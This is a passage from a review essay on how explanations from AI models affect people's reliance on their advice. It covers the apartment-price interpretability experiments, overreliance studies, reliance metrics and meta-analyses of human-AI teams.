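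### Flat pay and missing information

Participants received $2.50 in each of the first two experiments, $1.50 in the third and $1.00 in the fourth, regardless of how accurate their estimates were. Flat pay is common in this kind of research. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed studies of AI-assisted decision-making, and more than 40% of the papers that described their payments mentioned a base payment and no bonus. They warn that money may motivate people on crowdsourcing platforms more than the imagined stakes of the decision do. Participants on flat pay can finish fastest by entering a plausible number and moving on. Because participants were randomly assigned to displays, those who made little effort should be about equally common in each group, so the comparison between displays remains fair. But the size of the difference may not be the same for people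 with money at risk.

A stricter objection is that participants may not have had enough information for their errors to count as bias. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can attribute poor performance to bias only if participants had the information an ideal reasoner would need, including how their answers would be scored. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions, only 10 met this standard. Participants in the apartment study were told to estimate the selling price and that they would see how they had done overall, but they were given no scoring rule. None of the practice apartments was a one-bedroom with more than one bathroom, so participants had to judge the value of extra bathrooms from general knowledge. This makes it hard to say how low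 a reasonable estimate should have been. It matters less for the claim that coefficients pulled estimates upward, because that claim compares groups with the same gaps in their information.

### Limits and design advice

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested laypeople using linear regression models in a single domain, in short sessions. Data scientists, doctors, or people using decision trees or neural networks might behave differently. The choice of features could also matter. Participants may have found it odd that a model would consider bathrooms and ignore bedrooms, and nobody told them that the other six features would barely improve its accuracy. The researchers think the black-box results may extend to complex models, since participants had no reason to suspect that a simple formula produced the predictions. That is plausible for how people treat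 a hidden model. But because both models were equally accurate by design, the results do not show whether people should accept a less accurate model in order to see its formula.

The researchers advise designers to warn users when a case is unusual, ask for users' own estimates before showing them the model, and hide the model's internals until users ask for them. Experiment 4 supports the warning, though the researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual. A real system would need a second model to detect such cases, and it would miss some and raise false alarms about others. Experiment 3 indirectly supports asking for estimates first, but none of the experiments tested showing the internals only on request. The researchers do not advise against simple, clear models. People may be more willing to adopt them, and because accuracy was so similar across the displays, any model that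 people use would be better than none.

### One property or several

The clear two-feature model was best for simulation and worst for catching the mistake, but this does not refute the claim that interpretability is a single latent property behind these outcomes. One property can have effects in opposite directions. For example, an illness can raise body temperature and lower appetite, and a doctor can infer the illness from both.

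The full rankings are harder to reconcile with a single scale. If all four displays lay on one scale, and each outcome steadily rose or fell along it, any two outcomes would rank the displays in the same order or in exactly reverse order. For simulation, the ranking from best to worst was clear with two features, black box with two, black box with eight, and clear with eight. For the three-bathroom apartment, it was black box with eight, black box with two, clear with eight, and clear with two. These orders are neither the same nor reversed, and both reappeared in experiment 2. Some of the differences between neighbors are small, but the eight-feature displays still don't fit a single scale, because the black box beat the clear version on both outcomes, while with two features the clear version did better on simulation and worse on the apartment.

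The most similar study of the time produced more consistent results. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had 900 people work with sets of if-then rules. Newly defined concepts slowed people down more than longer or more repetitive rules did, and the trends were similar across three tasks. But all three tasks required people only to reason correctly from the rules they saw, not to judge whether the rules themselves were wrong.

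Someone who thinks interpretability is a single property could reply that the displays changed both how well people understood the model and how much attention they had left for the apartment. That may well be right, but then catching a mistake measures more than interpretability. One could also treat interpretability as a summary of several abilities that need not rise together, much as socioeconomic status combines income and education. But a summary has to weight those abilities, and the weights depend on what the model is used for. A designer who wants field workers to apply a rule from memory has good reason to choose the clear two-feature model, but that display was the worst of the four for a designer who relies on users to catch bad predictions.

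## Explanations, overreliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers now use the term overreliance for following an AI's advice when it is wrong, as in accepting $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right, and appropriate reliance is avoiding both errors. All three terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, meaning a belief or feeling that the system will do well. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it.

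Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. In the first apartment experiment, greater confidence in a model did not lead people to follow it more closely. People can also rely on an AI without much confidence in it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues analyzed participants' comments on how they had used an AI's advice, and 13% said they took its answer when they couldn't decide for themselves.

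Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This is harder to achieve than improving the person's performance. Someone who copies a much better AI becomes more accurate, but no more accurate than the AI alone.

### How later authors used the apartment study

The apartment paper had been available as a preprint since 2018, so other researchers could use it before it was published at CHI 2021. Bansal and colleagues, who published at the same conference, listed it among eight studies of AI-assisted decisions in which the AI alone beat the team. They put the model's average error at $200,000. This is higher than the appendix prices suggest, but lower than the average error of people who used the model ($232,000) or worked alone ($331,000). Because the model was so accurate, the study had little chance of showing complementary performance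 on ordinary apartments.

Bansal and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid this pattern. The apartment study was only one of their eight examples, and their argument would stand without it. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) includes it in a table of 29 results. The paper also cites it as evidence that explanations from a simple model itself lead to no better decisions than post-hoc ones. The apartment study can't support that claim, because it included no post-hoc explanations.

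Other groups in the debate drew on different fields, one taking its designs from research on diagnostic errors in medicine and another its theory from behavioral economics. Where their results resemble those of the apartment experiments, the similarity is better read as independent support than as a sign of the paper's influence.

### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to give teams a fair chance. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

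Unlike participants in the apartment study, those in this one were paid for accuracy. They earned five cents for each correct answer about a review and a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could do by copying the AI. The researchers recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening.

For each task, one group worked without the AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, a percentage meant to show how likely the recommendation was to be right. The other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT. Some explanations covered only the AI's top answer and others its top two. An "adaptive" version added the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

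On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone 84%, but people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. Teams also beat both people and AI on the other two tasks. Adding explanations didn't measurably improve the teams' scores. When the AI explained its top answer on beer reviews, teams scored 88%, not significantly different from 89%. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that these explanations probably added no more than about one percentage point.

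This average combined two opposing effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong about book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% over showing the AI's confidence alone. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were on ones that people found easy. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that those who saw the AI fail on easy reviews learned to ignore it. In the comments the researchers analyzed, 30% of book-review participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of LSAT participants.

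Better explanations didn't solve the problem. One of the researchers selected convincing phrases from the reviews by hand. Participants tended to rate these explanations as more useful than the AI's, but the explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. The LSAT explanations all came from people, including the arguments for wrong answers. The harm on that task therefore shows how persuasive a competent argument for a wrong answer can be, rather than how good AI-generated explanations were in 2021.

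In both studies, people sometimes did worse on the cases the AI got wrong when they saw more of its reasons. But Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with a display that already showed the AI's confidence, which was a useful warning. The apartment experiments never showed a confidence score, so they didn't test whether coefficients would mislead people who had one.

### More thought or easier checking

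A common account of overreliance is that people follow their general impression of the AI instead of studying each piece of advice. The mere presence of an explanation may improve that impression. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to interrupt this habit with "cognitive forcing", a technique from medicine that makes people stop and think as they make a decision.

Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In one forcing design, participants decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, these designs reduced overreliance but did not eliminate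 it.

The results give some support to the apartment paper's advice to ask for users' estimates first and to show a model's internals only on request. The support for hiding internals is indirect, because the button concealed the recommendation as well as the explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and trusted them least. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. According to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, the forcing designs also made people follow correct advice less often. A design that makes people more skeptical of all advice will lead them to reject more wrong advice without helping them tell which advice is wrong.

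Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that overreliance is partly a choice about effort, and that many people will skip checking an explanation if it takes as much work as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, who decided which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

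The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, where solving the maze alone was hard and following a line was still fairly easy. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked less well than highlighting. When the researchers colored everything after the illegal crossing blue, none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Overreliance also fell when the researchers raised the reward for a correct answer from one cent to fifty, which strengthens the worry about flat pay in the apartment study.

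These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the conditions were favorable because every wrong answer came with a visible error in its explanation.

Fok and Weld argued more generally that an explanation improves a decision only insofar as it lets the user verify the answer. A route through a maze does this, as does a passage from a trusted source that states where Einstein was born, but a list of important features usually does not. Their table includes 21 results without complementary performance, among them the apartment study, and they judged that none of the explanations involved allowed verification. The explanations in the five clear successes all allowed it. Three other results looked like successes, but people had done as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

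The theory fits the apartment experiments. A participant can verify that the coefficients add up to $1.5 million, but the sum doesn't show what a buyer would pay. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation may expose a flaw in the model's reasoning, as a coefficient of $350,000 for each extra bathroom might have done. They think this rarely works, because an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason or right despite a bad one. The neat split in their table is weaker evidence than it appears, because they decided which explanations allowed verification and the tasks differed in many other ways. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard it was to check the AI's answer within a single task.

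### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance is usually defined by how a decision turned out. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications that receive the same AI recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by this definition the lender should have followed the advice once and rejected it once, despite having no way to tell the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could know. By this standard, following the apartment model on an ordinary apartment was sensible even if that apartment sold for much less than predicted.

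Scoring reliance also requires knowing what people thought before they saw the advice, which is why the third apartment experiment used the weight of advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares several scoring systems, two of which use both the initial and the final decision but can still label the same behavior differently. When a person abandons a wrong answer for the AI's correct one, this is correct reliance under one system and "beneficial over-reliance" under the other. Rates of overreliance from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same definition.

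Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, tried to define reliance more rigorously. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. She can lose accuracy either by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or by following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 20 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 12 and the person on 8. Always following the AI would yield 12 correct answers, while an ideal reasoner who could tell which of them was right each time would get all 20. The person follows the AI 12 times, as often as the ideal reasoner would, but in 2 of those cases her own answer is right. She therefore also rejects the AI's advice twice when it is right, and ends with 16 correct answers.

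Guo and colleagues separate the two losses with four scores. R₀ is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall, and R is the ideal reasoner's score. Rₘ is the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level, and B is what she actually scored:

- reliance loss: (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)
- discrimination loss: (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

In the example, the reliance loss is (20 − 20) / 8 = 0 and the discrimination loss is (20 − 16) / 8 = 0.5. This person needs to know which cases the AI gets wrong, and telling her to trust it more or less would not help.

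Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed the LSAT data from Bansal and colleagues. Participants followed the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only a little. Most of their loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. The main analysis probably overstates how much better participants could have done, because its ideal reasoner in effect knows the outcome of every case in the data. Guo and colleagues report, however, that a more cautious calculation supported their conclusions. They also reanalyzed an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which the AI was far better than people, and found that even an ideal reasoner would have gained almost nothing from people's judgments. Bansal and colleagues had already criticized that experiment and the apartment study on the same grounds.

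If discrimination is the main problem, an explanation should tell people what they don't already know. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They adapted SHAP, a widely used method that scores each feature's contribution to a prediction, to highlight information the human decision-maker has missed. Adding these explanations to an AI's predictions reduced people's errors more than adding ordinary SHAP explanations did.

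### Pooling the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as the difference between two average scores, divided by the spread of the scores. On this scale, people with an AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither giving the AI's explanation nor showing its confidence made a significant difference.

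Relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average, and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice. They propose that researchers focus less on explanations and more on who does which part of a task.

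That advice may have been premature. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. Only 10 papers included such feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, teams did better by 0.30, but this estimate rests on only 24 results and is compatible with no benefit. No experiment had deliberately varied feedback, so the difference may have another cause.

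Still, people plausibly need feedback to learn how useful an explanation is. This is relevant to the apartment study, where the practice rounds gave participants no chance to learn that the formula failed when an apartment had too many bathrooms.

### Explanations from language models

Most of these experiments involved models that classify cases or predict numbers. Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, but these explanations are arguments that the answer is correct and need not describe how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to them. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan is also an author of the apartment paper.

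Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. They then gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the model.

| Display | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when the model was wrong |
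|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found on two of their three tasks. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. But participants clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time, so checking sources can explain only part of the difference. Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

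Which display is best depends on how often the model errs. When half the model's answers were wrong, people answered correctly most often when shown sources alone, averaging 52.6%. A calculation from the table shows that, if people behaved the same way with a more reliable model, they would do better with both an explanation and sources once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. The gain from accepting more of its right answers would then outweigh the harm from accepting more of its wrong ones. People would still accept more wrong answers, though, which matters most where a single mistake has serious consequences.

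Some of the false explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves than when they were consistent. This agrees with Fok and Weld's theory, since a contradiction lets a reader find the error without outside knowledge. But only three of the twelve false explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

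The largest recent synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find studies and extract the data, and checked small samples by hand. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI's own score, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with an effect size of 0.35. The earlier meta-analysis had found the same pattern with very different models.

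This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from those without in other ways. The finding also doesn't show that explanations help people spot errors, because when an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept its answers more often will improve their scores.
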